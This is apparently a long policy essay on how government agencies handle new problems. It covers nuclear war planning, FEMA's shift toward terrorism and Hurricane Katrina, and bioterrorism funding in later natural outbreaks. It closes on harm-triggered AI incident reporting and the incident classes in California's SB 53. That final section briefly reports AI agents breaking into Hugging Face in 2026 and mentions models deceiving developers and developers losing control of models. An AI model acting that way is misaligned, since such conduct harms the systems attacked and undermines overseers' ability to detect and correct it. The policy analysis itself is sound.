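Other organizations have changed much faster. Eden discusses the sinking of the *Titanic* and the failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, where engineers lacked knowledge that existed elsewhere. Zimmerman notes that each of Eden's civilian cases involved only one or two events, and that engineers quickly learned from them. A bridge collapse shows its designers that their calculations were incomplete, but nuclear planners never had to compare theirs with an actual war, and secrecy kept most outsiders from checking them.

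Government agencies can also move quickly. Law & Liberty's *Bureaucracy and Some Bureaucracy Problems* criticizes Wilson for underestimating how energetic they can be. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve received broad new powers and used them to great effect, for example by buying billions of dollars of mortgage-related securities. Under Attorney General Eric Holder, Justice Department lawyers investigated troubled police forces, threatened to sue cities and negotiated agreements that changed police training and record keeping. These examples are better evidence of vigorous action than of good results.

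The police work was new in scale, but lawyers already knew how to do it, and the head of the department had made it a priority. Social Security staff had to make a much bigger change, from helping applicants to doubting them. A new problem therefore seems most likely to get proper attention when failure is hard to deny, when the daily work resembles what staff already do, and when someone senior wants it done. This inference is only a rough guide, because it rests on a few cases that are not a random sample.

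Reputation is another reason to take on new work. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a study of American federal agencies between 1862 and 1928, Daniel Carpenter found that the Post Office and the Agriculture Department built reputations for competence and ties to many outside groups, which let them launch programs of their own that politicians then accepted. But concern for reputation can also make an agency refuse work, as the FBI seems to have done with narcotics. Agencies may avoid misalignment for the same reason, since they have little to show for preventing an incident.

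### Signs that an agency is recasting a new problem

Someone outside an agency can't observe its frame directly, but the mechanisms above should leave traces in what its staff do:

- Staff record new cases in old categories. If an incident form has to name an attacker or a victim, a case with neither ends up under the nearest heading or goes unrecorded.
- The agency's mandate grows, but it keeps hiring from the same professions, as the nuclear planners did when they relied on structural engineers.
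- Managers still reward the old output, such as the number of violations that inspectors write up. March (1991), in *Exploration and exploitation*, notes that organizations often make the choice between old and new implicitly, through their targets and incentives.
- Testers treat the new problem as a nuisance and design it out of their tests, like the fire-resistant house.
- Officials call the problem too uncertain to estimate, pay for little work on estimating it, and plan as if it were zero.
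- Officials compare the first results of a new method with the results of an old one that staff have practiced for years.
- The proposed remedy is one that the agency was already promoting before the problem appeared.
- Officials keep postponing a decision and asking for more research without saying what finding would satisfy them.

Most of these signs can have innocent explanations. An agency that has correctly judged a problem to be minor will also hire few specialists in it and set no targets for it. Repeated postponement is harder to excuse, because officials with honest doubts can usually say in advance what evidence would settle those doubts. Forms and job advertisements are the easiest to check, since agencies often publish both.

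## FEMA's turn to terrorism and Hurricane Katrina

Unlike nuclear war planners, a disaster agency is tested by every big storm. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates the US government's help in disasters, and it failed badly when Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005. A common explanation is that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government prepared for terrorism and neglected hurricanes. *Failing to Protect and Defend* (2005), a report by the opposition Democratic staff of the House Committee on Science, concluded within two months of the hurricane that Americans were "probably less secure today from the ravages of nature" than before the attacks.

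That explanation is partly right, but the failures of 2005 seem to have resulted more from how the government reorganized FEMA than from the terrorism mission itself. A clearer case of lock-in at the agency occurred in 1992.

### Cold War equipment and Hurricane Andrew

In *Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003*, the political scientist Patrick Roberts (2004) traces the idea of one organization for every kind of disaster to a 1948 report to the defense secretary, which proposed a civil defense body that would also help after natural disasters. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb and the Korean War began, federal preparedness for two decades mostly meant preparing for nuclear attack.

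President Jimmy Carter created FEMA in 1979 by combining the Pentagon's civil defense agency with more than 100 disaster programs. He moved their political appointees too, to avoid a fight with Congress, and the units worked largely separately. Ronald Reagan's first FEMA director, Louis Giuffrida, wanted the agency to lead on terrorism. His deputy drafted a secret plan that would have put FEMA in control of the country in a national crisis. The attorney general objected, and Giuffrida resigned in 1985 after a federal investigation into alleged fraud and mismanagement. Later directors did not share his interest in terrorism, but in the early 1990s about 38% of FEMA's staff, and 27% of its budget excluding disaster relief money, were still there for national security emergencies.

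Hurricane Andrew hit south Florida in August 1992 and left 160,000 people homeless. The local police, firefighters and emergency managers were victims themselves, so nobody could assess the damage. State officials kept asking what was needed, and local officials could only answer "everything". In an essay written for the Hoover Institution after Katrina, Roberts describes how FEMA's national security division controlled advanced satellite phones while its hurricane team, with communications down, bought walkie-talkies from the electronics chain Radio Shack.

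This looks like lock-in. Six weeks before Hurricane Andrew, FEMA's general counsel advised that the civil defense law gave no authority to respond to a natural catastrophe. According to an expert study that Congress commissioned after the storm, the national security staff would not lend their equipment for rescues because they feared exposing it to an enemy. The Soviet Union had dissolved eight months before the storm. A better use was feasible, since FEMA sent mobile communications vehicles, previously reserved for national security, to floods in the Midwest the next summer.

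William Cumming, a lawyer who worked at FEMA from its creation until 1999, disputes this account. He told Roberts that the agency had been lending out national security equipment since 1984, and that the secretive division was an easy scapegoat for a shortage of staff and money. He may be right about the shortage, since a few satellite phones would not have provided food for 160,000 people. But the legal advice of July 1992 suggests that any lending was legally questionable.

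### All hazards under James Lee Witt

President Bill Clinton appointed James Lee Witt, who had run emergency services in Arkansas, to lead FEMA in 1993. Witt organized the agency around the all-hazards approach, which means building capacities that are useful in any disaster. Evacuation plans, for example, help in a flood, a chemical spill or a bombing. The approach suited a small agency that could not predict which disaster would come next.

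FEMA already had a "dual use" policy that let states borrow civil defense equipment after a natural disaster, but they could seldom get through the red tape in time. Witt went further by abolishing the national security division, reassigning more than 100 of its staff and removing the security clearances of nearly 40% of the employees who held one. He also interpreted existing laws to let FEMA send people and equipment before a disaster struck. That was conversion, but Congress also helped by changing the rules themselves. It extended the civil defense law to all hazards in 1993 and repealed it a year later.

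FEMA had been widely ridiculed, but within a few years Clinton was calling it one of the most popular agencies in government. Some of that popularity came from spending, because the president declared more disasters each year than before and more money reached victims. Roberts adds that Witt was lucky, since no catastrophic disaster struck during his eight years as director.

A drawback of the reform was that FEMA's all-hazards approach came to cover mostly natural hazards. One longtime employee said Witt "reduced the importance of some hazards at the expense of others". Witt at first declined further responsibility for terrorism because he thought the threat was too unpredictable for FEMA to address well. Between 1998 and 2001, a national commission looking for an agency to lead domestic security judged FEMA's culture and capabilities inadequate.

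### Inside the Department of Homeland Security

On March 1, 2003, FEMA lost its independence and joined the new Department of Homeland Security. Its political leaders had a team design an approach to disaster response that would put terrorism first, then dropped it. Writing a year before Katrina, Roberts concluded that FEMA had kept its focus because politicians and the public valued it as a natural disaster agency. If so, the terrorism mission did not take over FEMA the way civil defense had taken over its predecessors.

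Instead, FEMA went through three reorganizations between 2002 and 2006 and lost programs and staff in each, according to a memo by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. A separate office in the department took over billions of dollars in preparedness grants and the job of writing a national response plan. Michael Brown, FEMA's director, warned that this would "fundamentally sever FEMA from its core functions" and break its relationships with states and emergency crews. The department's leaders had a reasonable motive, because the grants had become so numerous that a single office could manage them better. Roberts thinks they were right to group the grants, provided that the people who prepared for disasters stayed in close contact with those who responded.

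The department's grants to first responders, such as police, firefighters and ambulance crews, shifted toward terrorism. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed these grants in *Homeland Security* (2005). Three programs focused on terrorism received almost $2.4 billion in fiscal year 2005, roughly 71% of the total, while all-hazards programs received about $960 million. The two largest terrorism programs had grown from about $130 million in 2001 to almost $2 billion. Officials also based their planning on 15 imagined emergencies, 12 of which were attacks.

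These figures make the neglect of natural disasters look worse than it was. One of the other three scenarios was a major hurricane. Officials told GAO that they had left out common disasters, including floods, because the country already had well-tested ways of dealing with them. They used the scenarios to list 36 capabilities that first responders must have, and 30 of these applied to every kind of disaster. Five of the other six were for preventing an attack, for example by gathering intelligence. One expert described the response at the Pentagon on September 11 as five familiar jobs done together: a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control.

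First responders were still unhappy with federal training, exercises and grants. Of the 39 departments that told GAO whether these covered all hazards, 31 said they did not. They wanted equipment they could use every week, and one official worried about equipment "rotting on the shelf". GAO did not choose the departments at random, so the share may be different nationally. The report came out on August 11, 2005, 18 days before Katrina made landfall. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) suggested that the interviews might have foreshadowed what followed.

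### What failed in August and September 2005

Some of the worst failures had little to do with FEMA. Parts of the levees around New Orleans were badly built, which Roberts, in a Hoover Institution essay, attributes to poor planning and botched contract work. Local officials ordered the evacuation too late and did not provide for the poorest residents. Most of the roughly 900 people who died in the city were elderly, and many lived in nursing homes.

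Officials had rehearsed almost exactly this disaster in 2004, when FEMA brought together 50 organizations for a five-day exercise about a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam. The exercise assumed that 100,000 people would stay behind. FEMA's funding for Pam was cut after $850,000 had been spent. The 121-page plan left many matters "to be determined", and nobody had worked out what to do if communications failed. Walter Maestri, the emergency manager of neighboring Jefferson Parish, recalled that federal officials had confidently told everyone who would do what, and that local officials had believed them. Finishing the exercise might have exposed some of these gaps. Roberts's account doesn't show that the money cut from Pam went to terrorism programs.

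The federal response plan was also new. The department had adopted it in December 2004. It allowed officials to send rescue teams and supplies in a catastrophe without waiting for a state to ask. In Katrina, federal officials complained that state and local leaders had been slow to ask. The department later argued that the plan's section on catastrophes applied only when there was little or no notice, whereas forecasters had seen Katrina coming for days. The House Select Committee's *A Failure of Initiative* rejected this argument because the plan states only that a catastrophe *may* come without warning. The report accepted that Louisiana had been satisfied with the supplies FEMA sent ahead, but found that they were far from enough for a storm like this.

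The dispute over the plan is perhaps the best evidence that thinking about terrorism directly harmed the response. Unlike a hurricane, an attack usually comes without notice, so officials who were thinking about attacks might well have read the plan that way. But this is only an inference, because earthquakes also come without notice and the department may have been looking for an excuse afterwards.

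FEMA also had too few qualified people. Its response officials in Mississippi and Louisiana testified that the shortage had a major effect on the federal operation. *A Failure of Initiative* reports that the agency had lost a number of its top disaster specialists and senior leaders since 2002. The merger probably drove some of them out, but experienced civil servants were also retiring across the government.

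Communications also broke down, though not for lack of money. In 2003, New Orleans and seven surrounding parishes won a $7 million federal grant to put their emergency radios and telephones on one network. City officials could not choose between competing proposals, and nobody installed the network. A federal office that knew the city well might have helped them decide.

Brown became the public face of the failure. He had previously worked for the International Arabian Horse Association and had little experience of disasters. Senators who investigated the response found that he had not positioned enough people and equipment before landfall and had deliberately kept his superior, Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff, uninformed. Yet Brown had been right about FEMA's condition. Material appended to the Senate report, *Hurricane Katrina*, describes how he told President George W. Bush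 after the 2004 Asian tsunami that FEMA could not handle a catastrophe of that size. Brown said he repeatedly told White House officials the same thing, including the chief of staff, Andrew Card. Card had led the recovery from Hurricane Andrew in 1992, so he should have been able to recognize that FEMA was unprepared.

The White House published its own review in February 2006. According to American City & County's *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina*, the review called for a "culture of preparedness" in which leaders reward initiative and every level of government shares the work. That remedy implies that coordination failed, and the same failure could just as easily have spoiled the response to a terrorist attack.

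### How much the terrorism mission explains

Roberts calls the catastrophe "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were necessary to produce it. The levees would have broken and the evacuation would probably have started late however much the federal government focused on terrorism. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, argued that many complaints about FEMA's move into the department were unfounded but accepted that some were valid.

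The FEMA of the 1990s never faced anything like Katrina, so comparing it with the FEMA of 2005 makes the case against the terrorism mission look stronger than it is. FEMA's notorious failures in large hurricanes include Hugo, which hit the Virgin Islands and South Carolina in 1989, as well as Andrew and Katrina. All three came when security had a prominent place in federal disaster policy. But Andrew and Katrina also disabled the local people who normally respond first, and three cases are too few to show whether that or the emphasis on security mattered more.

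Funding is also weak evidence that terrorism displaced other preparedness work. Roberts found that grants for emergency preparedness and natural disasters rose slightly between 2001 and 2005, so terrorism's share of the budget grew without cuts to those grants. He thinks terrorism instead drew attention away from natural disasters. He writes that in many places, state and local officials had been drafting plans for terrorist attacks and had not refined their plans for natural disasters. GAO's interviews complicate this, because 61 of the 69 departments reported that their emergency plans covered all hazards. However, the Hurricane Pam exercise showed that such plans can still be vague.

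The reorganization is more likely to have done damage. FEMA's grants had given state officials a reason to work with it every year, and it had built relationships that it needed when a storm arrived. When another office took over the grants, FEMA's contacts with the states weakened. Preparing for terrorism didn't require moving the grants. The department could have spent the same money on terrorism and let FEMA distribute it, and a government could have moved the grants solely to reduce waste, even without a terrorist threat.

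Terrorism gave politicians the occasion to reorganize, but *Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006) argues that it was not their only motive. In this account, Bush first opposed a new department, then supported one partly to avoid losing a major fight in Congress. He made it far larger than anyone else had proposed in order to advance domestic aims unrelated to security. Agencies that received security duties without extra budgets had to take resources from their older work. The paper argues that the reorganization harmed homeland security as well. Its argument fits FEMA's loss of people and programs better than it fits the grant figures, and because it concerns the department as a whole, it can't establish what happened inside one agency.

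### The 2006 reform and Hurricane Sandy

The Senate investigators wanted to abolish FEMA and build a stronger organization within the department, but Congress kept FEMA and left it in the department. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006 returned most of the preparedness work, including the grants, to FEMA and limited the secretary's power to take its functions away again. The act also made clear that federal officials could send help in a catastrophe before a state asked. FEMA's head now had to have experience in emergency management. Witt had predicted this requirement in 1998, according to *Redirecting FEMA Toward Success*, a House Homeland Security Committee document.

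In October 2012, Hurricane Sandy struck New Jersey and New York. FEMA, then led by Craig Fugate, who had run emergency management in Florida, moved staff and supplies into the region before landfall. Its response drew much less criticism than its response to Katrina in 2005. FEMA was still part of a department founded to fight terrorism, so belonging to that department was evidently not enough to make it fail.

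Sandy was an easier test than Katrina because it killed far fewer people and the states it hit could do more for themselves. Several things had also changed since then, including the law, the leadership and the fear of another public disgrace, so nobody can credit the reform alone.

People still argue about where FEMA belongs. In a conversation published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Pete Gaynor, a former head of the agency, called moving it out of the department "a gigantic distraction" when so much else needed reform. Hurricane Sandy gives his view some support. But location matters because it determines who can take away an agency's staff and programs, a point Gaynor's remark leaves out. Before 2006, the department could do this to FEMA over its director's objections.

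## Bioterrorism preparedness in natural outbreaks

At FEMA, work on terrorism often competed with work on hurricanes. Preparations for a biological attack were more likely to be useful in natural outbreaks too, because patients need much the same care whether or not someone infected them on purpose. Five outbreaks have since tested this in the United States: H1N1 influenza in 2009, Ebola in 2014, Zika in 2016, COVID-19 in 2020 and mpox in 2022.

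Emergency legal powers and government payments to companies to develop vaccines helped repeatedly in natural outbreaks. The anthrax drugs and vaccines that took up much of the national stockpile's budget did not. Whether a tool was general or specific to one threat only partly explains whether it helped. Smallpox vaccine became the main vaccine against mpox, and masks, which work against many diseases, ran short in 2020.

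### What Congress built after the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone sent anthrax bacteria through the US mail. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. *Anthrax Bioterrorism* (Hughes and Gerberding, 2002) credits the discovery to an astute doctor and capable laboratory staff in Florida. Fear then created a great deal of work for laboratories. The Illinois health department's laboratories tested 1,496 environmental submissions, and all were negative (Dworkin, Ma and Golash, 2003, *Fear of Bioterrorism and Implications for Public Health Preparedness*).

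In 1999, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had used $51 million to start a stockpile of medicines for chemical or biological attacks. In January 2002, President George W. Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism appropriation. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, reports that $1.1 billion of this was for preparedness, disease surveillance and hospital capacity. Another $4.6 billion followed in June for medicines, vaccines and the security of the water supply, according to *Chemical or Biological Terrorist Attacks*.

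That year's Bioterrorism Act gave the Strategic National Stockpile its present name and created an assistant secretary for emergency preparedness at HHS. State health departments used federal grants to buy equipment and rehearse for attacks with smallpox or anthrax. The government also relied on the Laboratory Response Network, a group of laboratories that can test for dangerous germs using methods from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

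Companies had little reason to develop an anthrax vaccine that might never sell. In 2004 Congress created Project BioShield, which guaranteed a government buyer. It set aside $5.593 billion over ten years and let the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) commit money to products that needed up to ten more years of development. Within about a decade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*, HHS had committed $3.309 billion to products against anthrax, smallpox, botulism, radiation and nerve agents. SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, had spread internationally the year before the law passed, but the money was still for threats that the Department of Homeland Security considered possible weapons.

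Natural disease got more attention in 2005, when avian flu made headlines. The PREP Act of that year let the health secretary shield companies and health workers from most lawsuits over emergency drugs and vaccines. In 2006 Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays for the later and more expensive stages of developing medical products. BARDA's mandate covered natural threats from the start, so its work on pandemics was only partly a reuse of bioterrorism preparedness. Congress added programs that covered natural disease but kept the narrower purpose of the older BioShield program.

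### Emergency powers and vaccine contracts

The BioShield law also introduced the emergency use authorization. Normally the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a medical product before anyone can sell it. In an emergency, the health secretary can declare that circumstances justify an exception. The FDA may then allow an unapproved product, or a new use of an approved one, if it is reasonable to believe that the product may work and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. These conditions are the same whether the disease occurred naturally or was spread by terrorists.

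In 2009, HHS used this power to ease the distribution of two antiviral drugs against H1N1 and allow their use in younger children. HHS also used it for certain respirators and a diagnostic test. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached Americans under the same power in 2020.

The power proved useful again in August 2022, when mpox vaccine was scarce. Doctors normally inject 0.5 milliliters of the vaccine, JYNNEOS, beneath the skin. The FDA authorized injecting 0.1 milliliters into the skin itself, so the same supply could provide up to five times as many doses. GAO's *Mpox Response Highlights Need for HHS to Address Recurring Challenges* (2024) reports that officials in several places struggled to give these injections because the vaccine came without the right needles and syringes, though some also said that access improved.

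A legal power to release medical products costs little to keep and, unlike a stockpile, doesn't expire, but it is useful only if a product exists. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, doctors could give experimental treatments to a few evacuated Westerners, but vaccines still needed trials in West Africa. By the time researchers had agreed on the trial designs and finished the studies, the outbreak had largely subsided.

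Development contracts were meant to fill this gap. In *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*, Sharfstein and Lurie (2023) credit powers from the 2006 law with allowing the government to contract for several COVID-19 vaccines at once, which mattered because nobody knew which would work. HHS also invoked the PREP Act, which removed most of the manufacturers' legal risk, although it is hard to say how many would have held back without it.

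Bioterrorism programs don't deserve all the credit for the vaccines. Sharfstein and Lurie say that research prompted by SARS led to the choice of which part of the virus to target. They also attribute part of the progress in mRNA technology, which some of the vaccines used, to the search for better flu vaccines. The 2009 H1N1 vaccine likewise depended on a reserve of eggs for growing flu vaccine, which the government had funded to prepare for pandemic flu. Lurie ran the federal preparedness office for much of this period, so her praise for the contracts deserves some caution and her criticisms of preparedness elsewhere in the paper are more persuasive.

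### Masks and the stockpile's budget

The stockpile's staff and warehouses were useful for more than terrorism. During the Ebola outbreak, HHS sent protective equipment and stockpile staff to help in the United States and West Africa. In 2016 the staff bought insect repellent and assembled Zika prevention kits for pregnant women. These operations were small and depended more on people who knew how to buy and ship supplies than on anything already in storage.

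H1N1 required far more. The government distributed 85 million N95 respirators, masks that filter out most airborne particles, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. Congress had paid for them with emergency funds in 2007 and 2009. The Washington Examiner's *Federal stockpile of N95 masks was depleted under Obama and never restocked* puts the number used at 100 million. A federally backed task force and a safety equipment association recommended replacing the masks afterwards, but the government replaced few of them.

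GAO's *HHS Should Address Strategic National Stockpile Requirements and Inventory Risks* (2022) compares what was in stock just before COVID-19 with the 90-day supply that officials later decided they needed:

| Item | Held in December 2019 | 90-day goal | Share of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| N95 respirators | 12.6 million | 300 million | 4.2% |
| Surgical or procedural masks | 30.8 million | 400 million | 7.7% |
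| Gloves | 16.9 million | 4.5 billion | 0.4% |
| Gowns or coveralls | 4.8 million | 265 million | 1.8% |
| Eye protection or face shields | 5.8 million | 18 million | 32% |
| Ventilators | 19,000 | 168,000 | 11% |

At the rate implied by the goal, the N95s would have lasted less than four days. Officials set these goals during the pandemic, so the table shows an unexpected need rather than a missed target. They told GAO that the stockpile was not designed to supply states through a long nationwide emergency.

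The stockpile's spending reflected its original mission. From fiscal year 2015 to 2021, excluding COVID-19 relief money, HHS committed about $4.8 billion to medical products for the stockpile, nearly $3.5 billion of it for anthrax and smallpox. From 2015 to 2019, it spent about $33 million on ventilators and made no protective equipment purchase above $1 million.

The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020), citing the Washington Post, reports that officials had about $600 million a year and put lifesaving drugs and equipment first. This was defensible because hospitals could normally buy their own masks, whereas nobody could buy anthrax vaccine at short notice. That reasoning works in a local emergency but fails in a pandemic, when every hospital wants masks at the same time.

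Replacing the masks would not have required giving up much anthrax vaccine. If an N95 cost $1, replacing the 85 million would have cost $85 million, or about 2.4% of what HHS spent on anthrax and smallpox products in those seven years. Storing the masks and later replacing them would have added to the cost. Even with those masks, the stockpile would have held about 29 days' supply, which would have eased the shortage for a time but not ended it.

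#### Why the anthrax spending continued

This case shows increasing returns more clearly than most. An anthrax vaccine expires after four years and a smallpox antiviral pill after seven, so the government must replace each purchase or lose the protection. Officials who run the Strategic National Stockpile told GAO that for many years much of their budget had gone to maintaining what they already had.

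The suppliers also depended on the government. Experts reviewing the stockpile in 2016 identified five products that HHS should keep buying to keep factories running. Four were for anthrax or smallpox, all from one manufacturer whose main customer was the US government. HHS spent $1.7 billion on those four between 2015 and 2021. Officials kept the quantities they recommended stable so that companies could plan. If HHS had stopped buying, it might have had no supplier when it wanted to start again.

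The anthrax vaccine may have been worth buying even though it went unused, because a large anthrax attack could kill many people. The failure to fund masks makes a better case for lock-in, because masks needed only a small sum, which could have been found without abandoning anthrax preparedness.

### Smallpox vaccine in 2003 and 2022

Smallpox no longer occurs naturally, but officials feared that a terrorist or hostile state might have the virus. In December 2002, the Bush administration announced a plan to vaccinate health workers before any attack. The CDC wanted 500,000 volunteers vaccinated within 30 days, but only one state began vaccinating on the starting date, January 24, 2003. GAO's *Smallpox Vaccination* reports that the program had reached about 6% of the target by the tenth week. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) reports that 38,004 civilians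 had been vaccinated by July 25, or 7.6% of the target.

The armed forces vaccinated more than 450,000 people in roughly the same period, so a vaccine shortage can't explain the civilian result. PBS (2003) reported that many health workers refused because they worried about side effects. A National Academies committee found that nobody had made clear to them why smallpox was a priority or vaccination was urgent. The government's vaccine advisers had originally suggested vaccinating far fewer people. The program therefore failed at its intended job before any question arose of using it for something else. By August 2003 the committee's chair, Brian Strom, wanted to shift the focus from vaccination to "preparedness in general".

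Research on smallpox vaccines continued and eventually helped against mpox, though few people would have given that as the reason for it. The virus that causes mpox is related to the smallpox virus, so a vaccine against one gives some protection against the other. By 2022 the United States had more than 100 million doses of an older smallpox vaccine, ACAM2000, according to *Monkeypox*. But ACAM2000 contains a live virus that can multiply in the body, which makes it risky for people with weakened immune systems, and the outbreak disproportionately affected people with HIV. The newer vaccine, JYNNEOS, contains a virus that can't multiply in the body. In the evidence reviewed by *Recent Advances in Mpox Epidemic*, two doses of JYNNEOS were between 66% and 85.9% effective.

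When the first American case of the 2022 monkeypox outbreak appeared on May 18, the stockpile had 2,400 doses of JYNNEOS. WRAL's *U.S. Could Have Had Many More Doses of Monkeypox Vaccine This Year* reports that the stockpile had once held about 20 million doses, but officials had let them expire without replacing them. Another 372,000 doses were ready in Denmark, and the U.S. government owned enough bulk vaccine for about 16.5 million more, but nobody had put it into vials.

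HHS officials told GAO that they had intended the doses in the stockpile for a security incident, such as a bioterrorist attack, or for certain people at high risk, and that this contributed to delays. Their restriction resembles FEMA's reluctance to lend its satellite phones in 1992. However, the stockpile's 2,400 doses were enough for only 1,200 people, so the shortage mattered much more than the restriction.

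Accounts differ on whether officials then moved quickly enough. HHS's preparedness office, ASPR, says it ordered the 372,000 doses when only 35 cases were known, and that this was more doses than its strategy at the time required. WRAL reports that officials waited weeks after the first case before requesting delivery of most of those doses. Both accounts can be true, because there were still few known cases several weeks after the first. HHS ordered another 5 million doses in July, shortly before cases peaked.

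Canada also used its stock of smallpox vaccine. Montréal began vaccinating people exposed to mpox on May 30. *Summary of the mpox outbreak in Canada, April 28−December 31, 2022* attributes the speed of the response partly to regulators' decision in 2020 to extend the vaccine's license to related viruses. In the United States, JYNNEOS was already licensed for mpox, but the country lacked doses that were ready to use.

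ASPR shipped more than a million vials of JYNNEOS and over 40,000 courses of treatment, all originally developed for smallpox. HHS says it invested $1.94 billion in JYNNEOS over two decades. By November 2023, the United States had recorded 31,277 mpox cases and 55 deaths. Congress is unlikely to have spent that much on mpox alone, so without the fear of smallpox there would probably have been no comparable vaccine to order.

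### Laboratories and state health departments

After 2001, many of the country's roughly 2,000 public health laboratories bought equipment, hired staff and arranged to work around the clock. *Giants on Clay Feet* calls this a brief surge. Despite these improvements, the CDC failed to develop a COVID-19 test quickly, which Sharfstein and Lurie describe as a "catastrophic failure". For critical early months, doctors could not diagnose many patients and officials could not track the disease properly. The stockpile also had no nasal swabs.

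Mpox testing started much better. The laboratory network could use a CDC test that the FDA had cleared before the outbreak, and by June 2022 its national capacity exceeded demand. But patients in some areas had trouble getting tested. Doctors had to collect two samples from multiple sores, one for a network laboratory and one for the CDC to confirm the result. Commercial laboratories soon made testing easier to get. A laboratory network can help in many kinds of outbreak, but it was much more useful when a suitable test already existed.

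Many state and local health departments learned to manage emergencies and respond quickly through terrorism-preparedness grants, and in 2009 health departments distributed the stockpile's H1N1 supplies. They found it harder to track school absences or vaccination rates, which required good data and regular contact with the public. After the 2008 financial crisis, tens of thousands of public health workers lost their jobs.

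A few months before COVID-19, the Global Health Security Index gave the United States 83.5 out of 100 for preparedness, the highest score in the world. During the pandemic, many health departments struggled to trace contacts, report cases and persuade people to accept vaccines. They had plans and had practiced them, but they had too few people to carry them out for months on end.

Money was not always available in time. Some officials told GAO that they could not at first use COVID-19 funds for mpox. After HHS declared an emergency in August 2022, they could use the funds only where staff did COVID-19 and mpox work together. Some federal grants arrived four or five months after mpox cases had peaked. Meanwhile, some health departments moved staff from other programs, including teams that handled sexually transmitted infections. GAO spoke to only 14 state and local governments, chosen partly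 because they had many cases, so other places may have managed better.

### Do general tools carry over better?

The emergency powers are the best evidence that tools built for bioterrorism also work in natural outbreaks. HHS used the same authorization process for flu drugs, coronavirus vaccines and mpox tests, without having to know in advance which disease would come. BARDA's contracting also adapted well, but it is weaker evidence because Congress had designed it partly for natural outbreaks. Anthrax vaccine, by contrast, was useless against all five diseases.

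Masks show that it isn't enough for supplies to be useful in many kinds of emergency if they aren't replaced. Masks helped in 2009, but the response used up much of the stockpile, and officials then spent their limited budget on other priorities and replaced few of them. Unlike emergency powers, which can be used repeatedly, masks have to be restocked after use. Even unused supplies need replacing, and the 20 million doses of JYNNEOS were lost because they expired and weren't replaced.

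Smallpox vaccine shows that a product made for one threat can be valuable against a new one if the two are closely related. Its usefulness in the 2022 mpox outbreak was partly luck, because the same stockpile would not have helped against a virus from another family. Developing JYNNEOS was a better investment for this purpose than stockpiling ACAM2000, because more people could safely take JYNNEOS.

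Analysts also risk calling a product "general" only after it has proved useful. Before 2017, experts advising HHS rated each product on five qualities, including flexibility, meaning how well it could address other threats. Comparing those ratings with what officials later used would be a fairer test than sorting the successes and failures afterwards.

### Rebuilding or diverting public health

People who thought bioterrorism money rebuilt public health could point to the laboratories, emergency training and vaccines it funded. The 2002 appropriation explicitly paid for surveillance and hospital capacity that would help in any outbreak. Once a preparedness office existed, Congress could also add natural threats to its responsibilities, as it did in 2006.

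Others thought the money pulled attention away from ordinary work. Sharfstein and Lurie describe preparedness programs with closets full of expensive new computers and communication devices that could not work together, while other parts of the same health departments had their budgets cut year after year. This frustrated state officials. In 2003, federal auditors warned that responding to bioterrorism depended on a strong public health system, which the new grants alone did not provide.

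Sharfstein and Lurie reject the claim that preparedness funding directly harmed the rest of public health. They think policymakers' mistake was to assume that health departments already had the staff, data systems and laboratories that emergency plans relied on. They seem right about the grants, since a department that receives money restricted to terrorism preparedness is no poorer than before, although its managers may spend time on exercises that they would rather spend on vaccination clinics.

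It is harder to say what Congress would have funded without the anthrax letters, but health departments would probably not have received the same billions for routine work. Congress did not redirect BioShield after SARS, governments cut public health spending after 2008, and H1N1 led to no major change in policy. Funding for a Zika vaccine ended when the epidemic subsided. This history suggests that most of the money would have gone to something other than public health or not been spent.

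The trade-off was more concrete within the stockpile. Congress set the annual budget, so money spent on one product was unavailable for another, and officials chose anthrax drugs over masks. Biodefense could also lose money to other purposes. By the time the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Project BioShield* summary appeared, Congress was debating whether to keep diverting BioShield's purchasing money.

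## Incident reporting triggered by harm

In a disease outbreak, sick people go to doctors, so officials soon learn that something is wrong. A misaligned AI system may not hurt anyone at first, so governments depend on its developer to report the problem. Most laws that require these reports use a harm trigger, so a developer has to report an event only after it has caused specified damage. California's law had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and state officials decided that the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

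### Why legislators choose harm

Harm is fairly easy to prove because a death or an injury leaves medical records, whereas people can argue indefinitely about whether a model deceived its developer. Companies care about this difference because they can be fined for failing to report. Californian business groups made a similar point in 2025 when they asked for a "brightline threshold" in whistleblower rules, because researchers may disagree about which actions are risky.

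A harm trigger also keeps the number of reports small. AI agents often do things that nobody expected, and a state office with few AI specialists could not look into every case.

Legislators can also borrow from product safety law, which sets a precedent for requiring reports of some near misses (events that could have become incidents but did not). In the United States, makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration, and they must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. Legislators writing AI laws have mostly not followed this precedent.

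The main drawback is that reports arrive late. Arnold and Llerena argue that if companies report only deaths and massive damage, the government will learn little it would not have heard anyway.

### The four classes in SB 53

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

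- **Weights:** someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured as a result.
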